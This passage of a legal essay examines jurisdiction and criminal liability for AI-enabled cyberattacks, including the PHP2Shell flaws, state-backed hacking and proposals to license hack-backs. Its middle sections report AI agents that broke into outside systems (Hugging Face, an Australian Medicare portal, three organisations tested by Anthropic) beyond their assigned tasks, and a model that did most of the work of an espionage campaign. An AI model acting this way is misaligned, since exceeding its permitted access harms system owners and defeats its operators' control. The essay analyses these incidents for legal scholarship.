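One argument for a heavier penalty is that AI lets one person attack many networks at once, and faster than their owners can respond. Another is that it lets people without much skill attempt attacks that once required a trained team. In February 2024 Lisa Monaco, then the US deputy attorney general, compared AI to a firearm, which makes many crimes more dangerous. She said prosecutors would seek longer sentences when misuse of AI had a similar effect.

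Lawmakers can punish large or dangerous attacks more severely without mentioning AI. A 2013 EU directive requires a maximum sentence of at least three years when an attacker uses a tool built for the purpose to affect a significant number of computer systems. The maximum must be at least five years if the attack causes serious damage or hits critical infrastructure. These rules would cover most of what makes an AI-run attack worse, and would also apply to a skilled team that did equal harm without AI.

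The argument about skill is harder to answer with harsher sentences, because it concerns how many people could attempt a crime, not how much harm each one does. Harsher sentences might deter some of them but would have little effect on attackers who expect never to be arrested. An offence of supplying attack tools, which the cybercrime treaties already require, could stop more people earlier.

An extra penalty for using AI would also create problems of proof. A court would have to distinguish someone whose agent ran the whole attack from someone who asked a chatbot to correct a line of code, and the attacker may have deleted the records that would show the difference. As AI becomes a normal part of writing software, the penalty would apply to nearly every hacker and would no longer single out the worst cases.

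Even if using AI to attack infrastructure justified a longer sentence, that would not be a reason to let more states try the crime. Murder with a gun may deserve more punishment than an unarmed assault, but that does not bring it under universal jurisdiction. AI could indirectly strengthen the case for wider jurisdiction if it made simultaneous attacks on many countries common.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

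Many people feared an attack of that kind in October 2026, when researchers disclosed two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, Whittaker (2026) explains that researchers had found several bugs in 2024 but could not exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif used AI to help develop working exploits and reported them privately to the foundation that maintains PHP. Large web hosts received fixes before the public release on 21 October.

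Some attackers knew about the flaws, called PHP2Shell, before the public did. Attempts to use them began on 17 October, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by the day after the release, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had yet worked. Japan's banks nevertheless went offline, apparently as a precaution.

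By 29 October, the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six confirmed break-ins, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026). Another company, Dream, described a suspected Chinese campaign in which attackers combined PHP2Shell with a separate Linux flaw to break into servers affiliated with the US government. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) calls the campaign AI-assisted and counts 25 servers, while *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) counts 24 firewalls and mentions targets in four countries. In a separate breach, attackers obtained password data and login secrets from a European government body and left signs that they had used AI agents, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (The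 Hacker News, 2026).

The reported damage was therefore mostly compromised servers and stolen credentials. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. Break-ins like these are illegal access under the cybercrime treaties, but nothing in the reports suggests a war crime or an offence under the aviation, shipping, bombing or nuclear conventions. The interruption at the Japanese banks may have had no offender.

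The episode supports the argument about speed better than the one about skill. AI helped turn bugs that researchers could not exploit in 2024 into a threat to most of the web, and Whittaker reports that many security specialists are surprised by how quickly AI can find and exploit flaws. But he thinks these flaws were hard enough to exploit that most attackers failed, and that those who succeeded early were highly skilled. AI also helped the defenders, since Calif's work gave the web hosts time to prepare. If prosecutors charged the people behind the two government breaches and sought a penalty for using AI, they would have to prove that the attackers used it, which investigators have so far only inferred from traces.

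### The five tests and the peacetime gap

A narrow offence of attacking infrastructure with AI could meet the test of a shared definition more easily than weight theft or self-replication. The bombings convention already defines the facilities, and the cybercrime treaties define serious interference with a computer system. An offence could combine the two and require an intent to cause death, serious injury or the extensive loss of an essential service. States would still have to agree on how long a blackout must last, or how many people it must affect, to count as extensive. Thresholds based on deaths and injuries would be easier to apply than those based on economic loss.

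It is less clear whether these attacks harm states in common. A blackout in one city usually harms one country, unless its grid supplies its neighbours. But grid operators in many countries buy the same equipment and software, so one flaw can expose all of them. A bomb in one city also mainly harms one state, yet governments accepted the bombings convention, presumably because any of them could be attacked next. They excluded entirely domestic bombings, and a treaty on infrastructure hacking could make the same exception.

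Ordinary jurisdiction leaves only a small gap. In the power-cut example, D has a strong territorial claim and every reason to use it, but it may be unable to get custody of the attacker, as with the hospital hacker. If he stayed in B, and B had joined a treaty requiring its members to prosecute or extradite such attackers, that duty would help more than universal jurisdiction, because B would break the treaty by sheltering him, whatever his nationality.

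Whether a state would protect the offender depends on who he is. Few governments would openly defend a criminal who caused deaths by holding a city's electricity to ransom. But governments carried out some of the best-known attacks on power grids. Wilmshurst and colleagues cite the Russian army, which hacked grids in Ukraine to shut them down. A foreign trial of the officers responsible would be a dispute between states from the start.

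States have not accepted universal jurisdiction over peacetime hacking of infrastructure, but the bombings convention, which has some 170 parties, requires its parties to prosecute or extradite people who bomb the same facilities. The Beijing protocol extended a treaty about armed hijackers to people who seize aircraft by computer. Extending the bombings convention in the same way would be a smaller step than agreeing on a new crime, because governments would be accepting a new means of committing an offence they already recognise.

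## Who is guilty when an AI agent chose the act

The power-cut example had an obvious defendant, because a man had told the agent to attack the grid. In mid-2026, agents run by American AI companies broke into other organisations' computers, and no one has shown that anyone told them to. A state can have jurisdiction over such a break-in and still have nobody to convict, because most international crimes and most hacking offences require intent.

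### The incidents

In early July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. On 11 July the models entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They carried out about 17,000 actions in under two days, according to the law-firm advisory *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). The Inquirer (2026) reported that the models reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

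Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a configuration error. Meta and Google later reported similar incidents, according to the Associated Press report *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026).

Another OpenAI break-in happened earlier but became public later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents released to the Australian parliament. On 19 June, Australian time, an agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or deleted anything.

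OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but did not tell the responsible agency until 10 September, when it emailed an address for public tip-offs. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay, as Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*. His government set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

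No prosecutor appears to have brought charges over any of these incidents. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that none had been brought by 13 October, though California's attorney general had opened an inquiry. In September, FBI director Kash Patel suggested that the bureau would focus on people who create models to commit crimes. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI faces a civil lawsuit over its agents' attacks.

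### Degrees of fault

Criminal law grades fault by the defendant's state of mind. A person acts with purpose if they want the result, and with knowledge if they are practically certain of it. A person is reckless if they see a serious and unjustified risk and take it anyway. Negligence means missing a risk that a reasonable person would have seen. Under strict liability, the prosecutor does not have to prove any of these.

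Suppose an agent assigned to collect health statistics breaks into a foreign government's database. The table shows what might put the developer who built the agent, the user who gave it the task, or the manager who approved its use at each level of fault.

| Fault | Developer | User | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Built it to break into databases | Told it to break in | Ordered staff to have it break in |
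| Knowledge | Was practically certain it would break in when refused access | Knew it could finish the task only by breaking in | Approved the task after learning this |
| Recklessness | Saw it try to break in during tests and released it unchanged | Saw it try once and ran it again | Read a warning and ignored it |
| Negligence | Never tested for the risk | Left it unsupervised without thinking about the risk | Never asked whether anyone had tested it |
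| Strict liability | Guilty even if careful | Guilty even if careful | Guilty even if careful |

Nothing published suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the Medicare breach or knew it would happen, so any case against the company's staff would probably have to be based on recklessness or negligence.

American courts treat defendants who deliberately avoided confirming a fact as having known it, under a doctrine called wilful blindness. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), another law-firm advisory, suggests that the doctrine could apply to a company that deploys highly capable agents and deliberately avoids asking how they complete their tasks. A manager who told staff not to look at the agents' activity logs would be avoiding the facts deliberately, but one who simply forgot to look would not.

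### Morris and the recklessness clause

Prosecutors charged Robert Morris over his 1988 worm under an earlier version of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused a loss. Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended the loss as well as the access, but the appeals court disagreed in *United States v. Morris* (1991).

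Cohen and colleagues see the case as support for holding AI companies liable, because the worm spread without further direction from its creator. The case does show that a person can be guilty of break-ins that a program carries out alone. But Morris designed his program to enter computers on which he had no account, whereas OpenAI had confined its July test to what it thought was a closed environment, and the Medicare agent had a research task.

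The Act now has a recklessness clause, which covers a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and as a result "recklessly causes damage". Cohen and colleagues argue that a prosecutor could call it reckless to run a model built to exploit software flaws, with its safeguards off and some connection to the internet. That may well be reckless, but under this clause recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional.

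Damage would be hard to prove too. The Act defines it as impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system, and an agent that only reads or copies files may impair neither. At Medicare, the agent created one small test file.

Most lawyers who have commented doubt that the incidents broke the Act, according to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026). Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, that he would not be looking at a charge under the present statute. Kiran Raj, another former department official, said it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies intended the break-ins. Michael Zweiback, who once led a federal cybercrime section in Los Angeles, was more open to a prosecution, telling Tucker that the department has statutes it could use against a company that tests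 its agents recklessly.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that reports of the July incident would read like an indictment if the words "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent". American law makes a company answer for crimes that its employees commit in their work, and an employee who broke into Hugging Face would have committed one. But a prosecutor would need to prove a guilty mind, which an AI agent cannot supply in the way an employee can.

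A federal appeals court took that view of the Act in August 2026, in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a civil case about an AI shopping assistant. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", according to the law firm ZwillGen. It held that the user, not the company that made the assistant, was probably accessing Amazon's computers. Its reasoning may not extend to the July incidents. *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes a passage in which the court noted that this assistant relied on its user's directions and could not operate wholly independently.

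Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know what its agents might do. By that reasoning, it matters when OpenAI learned of earlier incidents. The Medicare breach came before the Hugging Face one, but OpenAI's first known record of it dates from August. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that some employees had known for weeks before the story became public. If they knew before the July test, a prosecutor could argue that the company had been warned.

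Even then, someone can know that agents sometimes break into computers without knowing that a particular agent will. Ignoring that risk could be reckless, but the Act requires more than recklessness about the access. Mills reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would extend the Act to "AI agent operators".

### International crimes without a guilty operator

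The International Criminal Court usually convicts only people who meant to cause the harm or knew it would follow. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) distinguishes crimes that people commit with AI from harm that an AI system causes autonomously. Coco gives the example of a specialist who corrupts the data behind an enemy's autonomous weapon so that it strikes hospitals. The specialist is guilty in much the same way as someone who pulls a trigger.

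In another, harder example from Coco, a general sends an autonomous weapon into a city although he knows it has mistaken civilians for fighters before, and it destroys a school. He did not want this and could not be certain it would happen, so the ICC's usual standard may not cover him. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, however, accepted recklessness for the war crime of attacking civilians. Where that standard applies, Coco thinks the general could be guilty as a direct perpetrator. By inference, a national court exercising universal jurisdiction would apply its own state's version of the crime, so the verdict could depend on where police arrested him.

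Prosecutors might also use doctrines that make one person responsible for what another does. A person who commits a crime through someone else is guilty even if that other person is innocent, such as a courier who does not know that a parcel contains a bomb. Some scholars would treat an AI system as the innocent courier. Coco objects that the system is already an instrument, not a person used as one, so the human is simply a direct perpetrator. He accepts that the label makes little practical difference. Under either view, the human must still have had the intent that the crime requires.

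Aiding a crime might fit developers better, since the help can come long before the crime and from far away, but somebody must still have committed the main crime. If an autonomous system did everything and no human had a guilty mind, there is no crime for the developer to have aided. The ICC's statute also requires the helper to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, while other international tribunals have required only knowledge. An intelligence officer who helps build a system that flags people by ethnicity, aware that the government may use it to persecute them, could be guilty under the knowledge standard but not under the ICC's.

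Superior responsibility has a lower standard of fault. A military commander is liable if he should have known that his subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them, a standard close to negligence. But subordinates must be people who can commit crimes, and Coco doubts that software qualifies. A commander can still be responsible for soldiers who misuse an AI system.

A manager is more likely to be guilty for failing to act. If he has a legal duty to stop a system, realises that it is attacking civilians and deliberately lets it continue, he can be a perpetrator himself. The prosecutor then has to prove what he knew during the attack, not what he could have predicted when he approved the system.

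### Proposals to fill the gap

The Medicare breach resembles a situation in Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) in which a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime while pursuing it. The user and the developer may not have foreseen the crime, and the agent has no legal personality. Krook calls this a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004, and proposes several offences to fill it.

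He would make users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. Prosecutors would then not have to prove what anyone was thinking, but common knowledge about AI changes quickly. In June 2026 few people would have expected a request for research on medical spending to end in a break-in, but by October anyone who followed the news might have. A user who took every reasonable precaution would also be as guilty as one who took none, though a judge could give a lighter sentence.

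Christine Carpenter, whose work Coco discusses, would limit strict liability to "ultrahazardous" AI attacks. A court would consider how large the risk was, whether reasonable care could have removed it, and how unusual the activity was. Coco suggests lawmakers could consider punishing negligence, which would at least spare people who had been careful.

Krook also proposes an offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards. This fits ordinary criminal law more easily, because it punishes a person's deliberate act before the agent caused any harm. It would apply well to a user who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and then gives it a task. Developers are a harder case, because they reduce safeguards to find out what their models can do, as OpenAI did in July. Without an exception for testing, the offence would criminalise useful safety work, but with a broad exception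 it would not cover the Hugging Face incident. A narrower exception could protect only tests that met set standards of isolation.

Krook suggests that developers should have corporate duties and face strict liability for harm to the public. Dozens of people may have shaped an agent's behaviour without any of them being seriously at fault, and charging the company avoids singling one out. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime already requires its parties to make companies liable when poor supervision allows someone under the company's authority to commit an offence for its benefit. This covers only offences committed by natural persons, but a new rule could extend it to AI agents. California has taken a similar step in civil law. According to Alston & Bird, defendants there generally cannot avoid liability solely because an AI system acted autonomously.

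Universal jurisdiction would be hard to use against companies. The ICC can try only natural persons. A national court could fine a foreign company, but might be unable to collect unless the company had assets in the court's country.

There is also little precedent for universal jurisdiction over careless conduct. Torture and the offences in the bombings convention must be intentional, and seizing a ship or an aircraft is a deliberate act. The closest exceptions are recklessness in attacks on civilians and the responsibility of commanders, but both apply to conduct in wars or atrocities that already fall under universal jurisdiction. A government might well defend a major company over an accident, even if it would not defend a pirate.

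The law on pollution at sea offers a partial precedent. Under article 218 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a port state may bring proceedings against a visiting foreign ship for an illegal discharge on the high seas, even if the discharge did not affect that state. The article does not require the discharge to be deliberate. However, the Convention generally allows only fines for such violations, and the ship's flag state can usually take over the case. If states agreed to wider jurisdiction over careless AI developers, they might accept fines more readily than prison sentences.

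### Putting the AI on trial

A few scholars would make the AI system the defendant, at least where no human is at fault. They argue that as systems become more independent, the law should eventually treat what a system does as its own act. One point in their favour is that the law already punishes companies, which have no minds either.

Most scholars reject the idea that an AI system could itself be guilty. Coco argues that AI systems, as people usually understand them, lack the awareness that intent and recklessness require. He adds that punishment makes little sense for something that cannot suffer consequences or feel guilt. Krook also finds the proposal unsatisfying on practical grounds.

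The comparison with companies has limits too. A fine gives a company's owners and managers a reason to change how they behave. An agent usually has no money of its own, so its operator would have to pay, and a court could fine the operator directly. Deleting the agent might prevent further harm, but a regulator could order that without a trial. Treating the agent as the offender might also help its developer avoid blame.

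Jurisdiction would raise further problems. An agent has no nationality, and a state that seized one copy would not have custody of the others.

### Who could try the Medicare case

Australia has the clearest claim to jurisdiction over the Medicare breach because the agent broke into an Australian government system. It might also invoke the protective principle, though running a statistics portal is hardly an essential state function. A claim based on the victims' nationality would add little, since the prime minister said no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

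The United States could claim jurisdiction over OpenAI as an American company, and over any staff who ran the agent from American soil. If the person who gave the agent its task was a Canadian citizen, Canada could claim jurisdiction over that person too. A country whose servers only carried the traffic would have a weak claim, like state C in the earlier examples.

State F would have no claim to jurisdiction. The breach was not a war crime or any other crime under universal jurisdiction. The UN cybercrime convention has an optional clause covering suspects who are present in a state's territory, but the convention was not in force.

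Universal jurisdiction would have added almost nothing, because two states already had good claims and OpenAI had identified itself as the operator.

The American government might choose to protect an American company. Techdirt quotes the news site TechCrunch's suggestion that prosecutors might be keener to bring charges if a Chinese company's agents had carried out such attacks. Even then, F would not need a right to hold its own trial, because if Australia charged an OpenAI manager who later travelled to F, Australia could already ask F to extradite him.

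Proving an offence would be harder. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) shows that some people in Australia favour a prosecution. Australia's federal criminal code is unusually helpful to prosecutors because it lets courts attribute fault to a company whose culture tolerated or encouraged breaking the law. But an "employee, agent or officer" must still have carried out the act. "Agent" here seems to mean a person with authority to act for the company, so a court would have to interpret the word more broadly to include software.

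The legislation planned for 2027 could create an offence that does not depend on such a person. It probably would not apply to a breach in June 2026, because criminal laws do not normally punish conduct that predates them. For later breaches, Australia could try a company or manager within its reach. But if the new law made operators strictly liable while American law still required intentional access, the United States could refuse to extradite a manager because his conduct was not a crime under American law.

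## Privateers and state-backed hackers

Privateers did much the same thing as pirates, but with a government's licence. Some governments now use private hackers in a similar way, so a foreign court that wants to try the hackers may also have to deal with the government behind them.

### The commission and the prize court

Privateering licences began in the Middle Ages, when a merchant robbed by foreigners could ask his ruler for permission to recover his losses from them. In wartime, rulers began to issue letters of marque that were valid against any enemy ship. The letter, also called a commission, named the enemy and did not allow the crew to plunder property on land.

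When privateers stopped a ship, their officers examined its papers to find out who owned it. If it seemed to belong to the enemy, they put some of their own men on board and sent it to a port, where a prize court decided whether the capture was lawful. If the court approved, the privateer's owners, backers and crew divided the proceeds of the sale, and the government usually took a share.

Prize courts sometimes ruled against the captors. According to the Cato Institute, an American think tank, a court annulled the first two American captures of the War of 1812 because the skippers had not yet had a chance to learn of the war. Congress also made privateers post a bond based on the size of the crew, which they lost if they broke the rules. Steigelman's *The Promise and Perils of Prize Law* argues that prize courts helped develop international law because their rulings affected relations between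 states as well as the private parties.

A privateer became a pirate by attacking without a commission or after it had lapsed. *Pirates of the Cyber Seas* (Dwan, Paige and McLaughlin, 2022) describes a French raiding party that surrendered after five days of fighting in 1582 and could not produce a commission. Its captors executed almost 400 men, although the men were obviously acting for the French Crown. After the treaties of Utrecht ended a European war in 1713, many privateers lost their sponsors and went on robbing. The British navy hanged large numbers of pirates in the 1720s.

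Privateers were useful because navies were expensive, even in peacetime, and governments were bad at collecting taxes. Dwan and colleagues add that states could not suppress robbery at sea, so they tried to direct it at their rivals.

### The Paris Declaration of 1856

When the Napoleonic wars ended in 1815, Britain had a large professional navy and no war to fight. It no longer needed privateers, and it could blockade the ports that sheltered pirates. Dwan and colleagues date the end of widespread piracy to about 1830.

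In April 1856, the powers that had just made peace after the Crimean War adopted the *Declaration Respecting Maritime Law*. Its first article reads "Privateering is, and remains, abolished". The declaration bound only the states that joined it, but nearly all maritime nations soon joined.

The United States refused to join the Declaration of Paris, arguing that a country without a strong navy needed privateers, according to the encyclopedia entry *Paris, Declaration of*. *The Declaration of Paris Negotiation* reports that Secretary of State William Marcy offered to join if the declaration also protected all private property at sea, except contraband. Spain and Mexico did not join until the early twentieth century. Congress did not approve an agreement renouncing privateering until 1961, when it did so implicitly by ratifying a UN convention on the high seas. The historian Michael Crawford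 attributes the delay to Marcy's condition, not to any wish to use privateers again.

This history suggests that states will struggle to agree on an offence while a major power still wants to use the conduct. The dates broadly fit, since Britain gave up privateers once it had a dominant navy, while the weaker United States held out. But a major power's loss of interest is not enough to make a practice a universal crime. When Britain turned against the slave trade, it could not persuade other governments to treat it as piracy. The end of privateering did not create a universal crime either. Unlicensed robbery at sea had been a crime everywhere long before 1856, and the declaration removed the licence that had excused privateers without creating a new crime or giving foreign courts jurisdiction.

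A sponsor may threaten retaliation to protect its privateers from prosecution. In 1861, during the American Civil War, the Union put captured Confederate privateers on trial as pirates. The Confederacy then chose captured Union officers to hang if the privateers were executed. The Union backed down and treated the privateers as prisoners of war.

### Are state-backed hackers privateers?

Dwan and colleagues find four similarities between privateers and state-backed hackers. Both attack targets that suit their sponsor, make a profit, prefer poorly defended victims, and work with considerable independence. A state that tolerates hackers also benefits as sponsors of privateers did, because the hackers are busy attacking someone else. The state can also find them more easily if it loses control of them.

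The main example is a July 2020 case in which the United States charged two Chinese former engineering students with hacking companies and dissidents. Prosecutors alleged that the men worked both for their own profit and for China's Ministry of State Security. It was the first time the United States had accused Chinese hackers of doing both.

Dwan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that "privateer" is the wrong legal label. International law now prohibits privateering, which was only ever lawful in war, and most state-backed hacking happens in peacetime. In an armed conflict, such a hacker already counts in law as a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities. The enemy may attack him while he does so and may prosecute him after capture, whatever his government promised him.

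They treat secrecy as another similarity, because privateers often hid their identity and produced their letters only after capture. They suggest that a captured hacker could likewise name his sponsor and escape personal liability. This comparison is weak. A letter of marque protected its holder because a government had formally issued it and would stand by it, whereas a hacker's sponsor usually wants to be able to deny involvement. A neutral merchant who lost a ship to a privateer also had a prize court to examine the capture and a bond from which he could recover, and a hacker's victim has neither.

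### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced that hackers had used its model Claude to run a spying campaign. Anthropic had detected suspicious activity in mid-September, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government bodies. Claude did 80–90% of the work, from scouting the targets to preparing stolen data for removal. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

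Arguing that the model did a large share of the work would not help the hackers in court, because they meant to break in. Any country where they broke into a computer could claim territorial jurisdiction. The United States might also claim jurisdiction because they used Anthropic's service, though this claim would be weaker if the servers only passed instructions on to targets elsewhere.

AI could help prove such cases, because a company that runs a model for its customers may have records of what they asked it to do. Investigators rarely have such records when hackers use their own tools, and they would not get them from the company if the hackers ran an open-weight or stolen model on their own machines. Account records also do not prove who was typing or who was paying that person, and a company's high confidence about who was responsible is not proof beyond reasonable doubt.

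### Obstacles to a trial

Extending the law of piracy to hackers would not cover those who follow a ministry's orders, because piracy requires private ends, and even the broader reading of that term excludes attacks a state authorised. The law could still reach a contractor who steals from a company for himself after work. With defendants like the two men charged in 2020, a court might have to decide whether a state authorised each intrusion.

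Immunity is a separate obstacle. In April 2000 a Belgian judge issued an arrest warrant for Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, then foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, over speeches that allegedly incited violence against Tutsis. In the *Arrest Warrant* case of 2002, the International Court of Justice held by thirteen votes to three that Belgium had violated his immunity, because a serving foreign minister is immune from criminal proceedings in other countries' courts, even for war crimes and crimes against humanity. Heads of state and government have the same immunity. All three lose it when they leave office, but they can still claim immunity for their official acts.

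An ordinary intelligence officer has no immunity based on his post, but his state may claim immunity for him on the ground that his acts were official. Lawyers disagree about the exceptions. In a 2022 draft, the International Law Commission excluded genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes, apartheid, torture and enforced disappearance from this immunity. The list includes no computer crimes, and several governments objected even to the exceptions it does contain.

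Some lawyers think an official also loses immunity for crimes committed on another state's territory without its consent. New Zealand convicted two French agents of manslaughter after they helped sink the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland in 1985, although France had admitted ordering the attack. Those agents were in New Zealand, however, whereas a hacker may act from their own country. The law firm WilmerHale (2026) notes that in *Kingdom of Bahrain v. Shehabi* the UK Supreme Court recently allowed civil claims against a foreign state for hacking people in Britain. The ruling suggests that courts may treat remote hacking as an act on their own territory, but it concerned damages, not criminal trials. It also would not help state F to prosecute, because no part of the crime happened there.

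A state that claims immunity for its hackers can no longer deny its link to them. In *Djibouti v. France* (2008), the International Court of Justice said that a state claiming immunity for its officials takes responsibility for any wrongful act they committed. If the state denies any link to the hackers, a court can accept that denial and try them as private criminals.

Proving that a government is responsible for a hacker's acts is harder. In a 1986 case brought by Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for abuses by rebels it had funded, trained and equipped, because it had not had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses happened. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted "overall control" of an organised armed group as sufficient, but in 2007 the Court kept its stricter test. Dwan and colleagues describe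 governments' relationships with hackers that range from closely directing them to repeatedly ignoring what they do, which would not meet the Court's test. The test matters more for holding a government to account than for convicting the hacker, who can be guilty whoever sent him.

Espionage also makes an international offence harder to define. States punish foreign spies under their own laws while sending spies abroad themselves, and no general treaty bans peacetime espionage. The United States accepts that governments spy for national security, but has tried to distinguish this from stealing trade secrets to help companies. Stealing a frontier model's weights could serve both purposes. An offence that covered all state-backed intrusions would include operations by most of the governments negotiating it, but an exemption for espionage might also exempt the campaign Anthropic disclosed.

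Even if a court overcame these obstacles, it would still need custody of the defendant, and Russia and China do not extradite their own citizens. The UN cybercrime treaty might require them to send the case to their own prosecutors instead, but a government is unlikely to prosecute hackers it employs.

### What indictments have achieved

The United States has been charging foreign state hackers since May 2014, when it indicted five Chinese army officers for stealing secrets from American companies. None of them has stood trial. In September 2015, after the United States had also threatened sanctions, China promised not to support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Security companies reported fewer such intrusions afterwards, but China was also reorganising its army, so it is hard to say how much the indictment contributed. The 2020 charges suggest that any effect did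 not last.

Prosecutors have had more success with people outside their sponsor's territory. In 2017 the United States charged two Russian intelligence officers and two hackers over a huge breach at Yahoo. One of the hackers, Karim Baratov, lived in Canada, and an American court sentenced him to five years in prison. The Russian officers remained out of reach. In the earliest known case, in 1986, West German hackers searched American computers and sold what they found to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. Dwan and colleagues report that a German court convicted members of the group but was lenient, partly because prosecutors could not prove substantial damage to West Germany or its NATO partners.

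Intelligence officers occasionally travel too. Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, in 2018 and extradited him to the United States, where a court sentenced him to 20 years in prison for trying to steal aviation secrets. Immunity did not prevent his trial, but China got him back in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

Indictments can therefore make evidence public, restrict where hackers travel and sometimes lead to a contractor's arrest. All of these cases rested on ordinary jurisdiction.

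### Licensing companies to hack back

Some American politicians want to revive letters of marque for use against hackers. The National (2026) reports that the United States last issued them in the War of 1812. "Hacking back" means breaking into an attacker's computers to gather evidence, recover data or stop an attack, and American law generally forbids companies from doing it. *Delegating Hacking Back* (Stener, 2026) describes how a bill to allow it failed in 2017 and again in 2019, amid concerns about misidentified attackers, foreign relations and immunity.

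In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert introduced the *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025*. The bill would let the president commission private groups to seize, outside the United States, the "person and property" of people he considers responsible for cybercrime. The groups would have to post a bond. The bill defines a criminal enterprise to include a foreign government, so they could apparently seize state property or officials. Kidnapping a suspect abroad would breach the other country's sovereignty, as Israel's capture of Eichmann did. Lawfare, a legal publication, found it unclear whether recovered money would go to the victims or the privateer.

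Senator Mike Lee and Representative Tim Burchett introduced a second bill in July 2026. According to *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026), from Lee's office, licensed hackers would have to post a bond, log everything they did and avoid knowingly targeting Americans. The president could use up to 15% of recovered assets for bounties, and nobody could sue hackers for acts their licence authorised.

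The government has meanwhile changed its policy without using letters of marque. Its March 2026 cyber strategy offered companies incentives to disrupt hostile networks, but Cooper, Chertoff and Pillay (2026) note in *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations* that it did not authorise them to attack anyone. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 12 August, set up a programme in which vetted American companies can spy on foreign criminal groups' computers and disrupt them, under contract to the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security. Officials must approve every operation in writing, and the programme's directors may not approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone.

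WilmerHale does not regard this as private hacking in the usual sense, because the government directs nearly every step. On 15 October, DiMolfetta reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (2026) that officials were preparing to appoint the programme's leaders but had not decided how to pay or protect the companies.

| | Privateer | State-backed hacker | July 2026 bill | August 2026 programme |
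|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Formal commission | Usually secret or informal | Letter from the president | Contract and written approval |
| Bond | Yes | No | Yes | At least $1 million, if officials require it |
| Check on what he takes | Prize court | None | Activity logs, but lawsuits barred | Supervision by officials |
| Reward | Share of the sale | Pay, plunder or both | Bounties | Not settled by mid-October |

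The case for these proposals starts from the failure of ordinary law enforcement. Rep. David Schweikert's office (2025) cites FBI figures showing that Americans reported $16 billion in losses from internet crime in 2024, a third more than the year before. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that companies could add speed and scale, since they run much of the internet and some have intelligence capabilities close to a state's. Disabling a gang's servers also has an advantage over universal jurisdiction because, unlike extradition, it does not require help from the gang's government.

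Critics doubt that companies can reliably identify attackers. At a discussion reported in IST's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), the security specialist Jason Kikta called it "farcical" to think that companies would be better at this than the National Security Agency. Hackers work through other people's computers, so a counterattack may damage an innocent hospital or business. Cooper and colleagues also warn that it could provoke a foreign government.

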